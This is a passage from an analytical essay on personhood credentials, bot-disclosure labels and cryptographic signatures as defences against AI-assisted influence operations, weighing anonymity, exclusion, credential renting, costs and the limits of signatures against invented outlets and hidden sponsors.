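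### Anonymity, exclusion and rented identities

Requiring an anonymous dissident to show an identity document could silence her, even though she deceives nobody. Proponents of personhood credentials reply that their system offers an alternative, because neither the issuer nor the site can connect her posts to her name. The cryptography supports this claim, but only for the credential itself. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that sites can still identify people by tracking their browsers, that users may stay silent because they don't trust the promise of anonymity, and that a hostile government could keep credentials from its critics. Having several issuers helps the dissident only if she can use one that her government doesn't control.

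Around 850 million people have no official identification, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may find it hard to obtain or keep a credential. The proponents suggest that some issuers could rely on something other than government papers, and that sites could use credentials for extra features without requiring them for basic access. They also argue that people without any proof may face growing suspicion anyway as AI accounts become harder to recognise.

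If credentials are optional, an operator can do without one, so the system limits influence operations only if the site or its readers give less weight to unverified accounts. This would also push comments from dissidents and refugees who lack credentials to the bottom of the thread. A site could reduce the harm by using credentials only where the number of people matters, such as in a poll or a count of likes, and leaving the comments open to everyone.

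The objection that people can rent out their credentials is harder to answer. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that the guarantees hold only to the extent that nobody can resell or share credentials or generate them with automated agents. Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to AI. They recommend expiry dates and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. Idena's very frequent checks made selling accounts less attractive but did not stop people renting them out. The proponents' better reply is that credentials can be useful without stopping every fake account, as long as they make it expensive to run large numbers of them.

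The available prices give a rough idea of what renting credentials would cost. Idena's members earned between $2 and $14 for each round of puzzles. If a rented credential cost the same, 1,000 of them would cost between $2,000 and $14,000 every one to three weeks, compared with a single payment of about $100 for phone verifications on X. This would probably deter a small marketing company, but it might not deter the clients behind the African freelancers, whose network spent around $107,300 on adverts.

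Some operations need few extra accounts. In 2026 Meta removed a network from France and Spain that used only eight Facebook accounts and six Instagram accounts, some apparently from account farms, yet its 24 Pages had about 184,200 followers. An operation with a large staff can also get around the limit. If the Chinese unit described earlier really employed 300 people, each could prove they were a distinct person and then post as somebody else.

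### Labels for bots and signatures for organisations

Some services let owners label their accounts as automated, which is useful for a weather service or a news feed. Covert operators will leave the label off, and a platform that adds labels itself must first detect the automation. Adler and colleagues note that some jurisdictions already have laws on disclosing bots, but that bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 had not become law when they wrote. The bills would have required people to disclose that they had used a bot but not whom it was acting for, which is usually what matters in an influence operation.

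Cryptography can make a declaration harder to fake. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an automated program signs its requests to a website with a private key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature identifies the program or the company behind it. Adler and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could instead prove that a verified person had delegated a task to it. If the agent broke the rules, the site could suspend that person's right to verify agents without learning their name. The nurse who has a chatbot post her translated comments could use such a scheme, but she would have to reveal that she was using software.

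The EU's wallet rules define identity data for companies and other legal bodies as well as for people, so a town council could prove that an account is its own. Because the platform would store the verified name with the account, the proof would apply to all of the council's posts, including short replies.

Signatures work best against impersonation. They could let readers tell a newspaper's real account from a copy, which would help against Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign that imitates the websites of real organisations. Signatures help less against an invented outlet such as "Pulse Media UA", one of the brands in a related network that Meta removed in 2026. The deception does not depend on copying a real newspaper, and the operators could register a company and sign everything correctly.

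According to economic theory, nearly all honest organisations will prove who they are if doing so is cheap and easy, so readers can reasonably distrust those that don't. Adler and colleagues make this argument about AI agents, and it applies to news outlets as well. But it fails where honest groups have good reasons not to prove who they are, as a newspaper in exile or an informal residents' group might.

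A valid signature also does not show who is paying for the posts. In 2025 Meta removed two supposedly independent African news brands. A freelancer in Cameroon had run them for most of their existence, probably for employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT. The freelancer appeared to have a communications agency with its own Facebook Page. Even if the agency had truthfully signed every post in its own name, readers would not have learned of RT's likely role.
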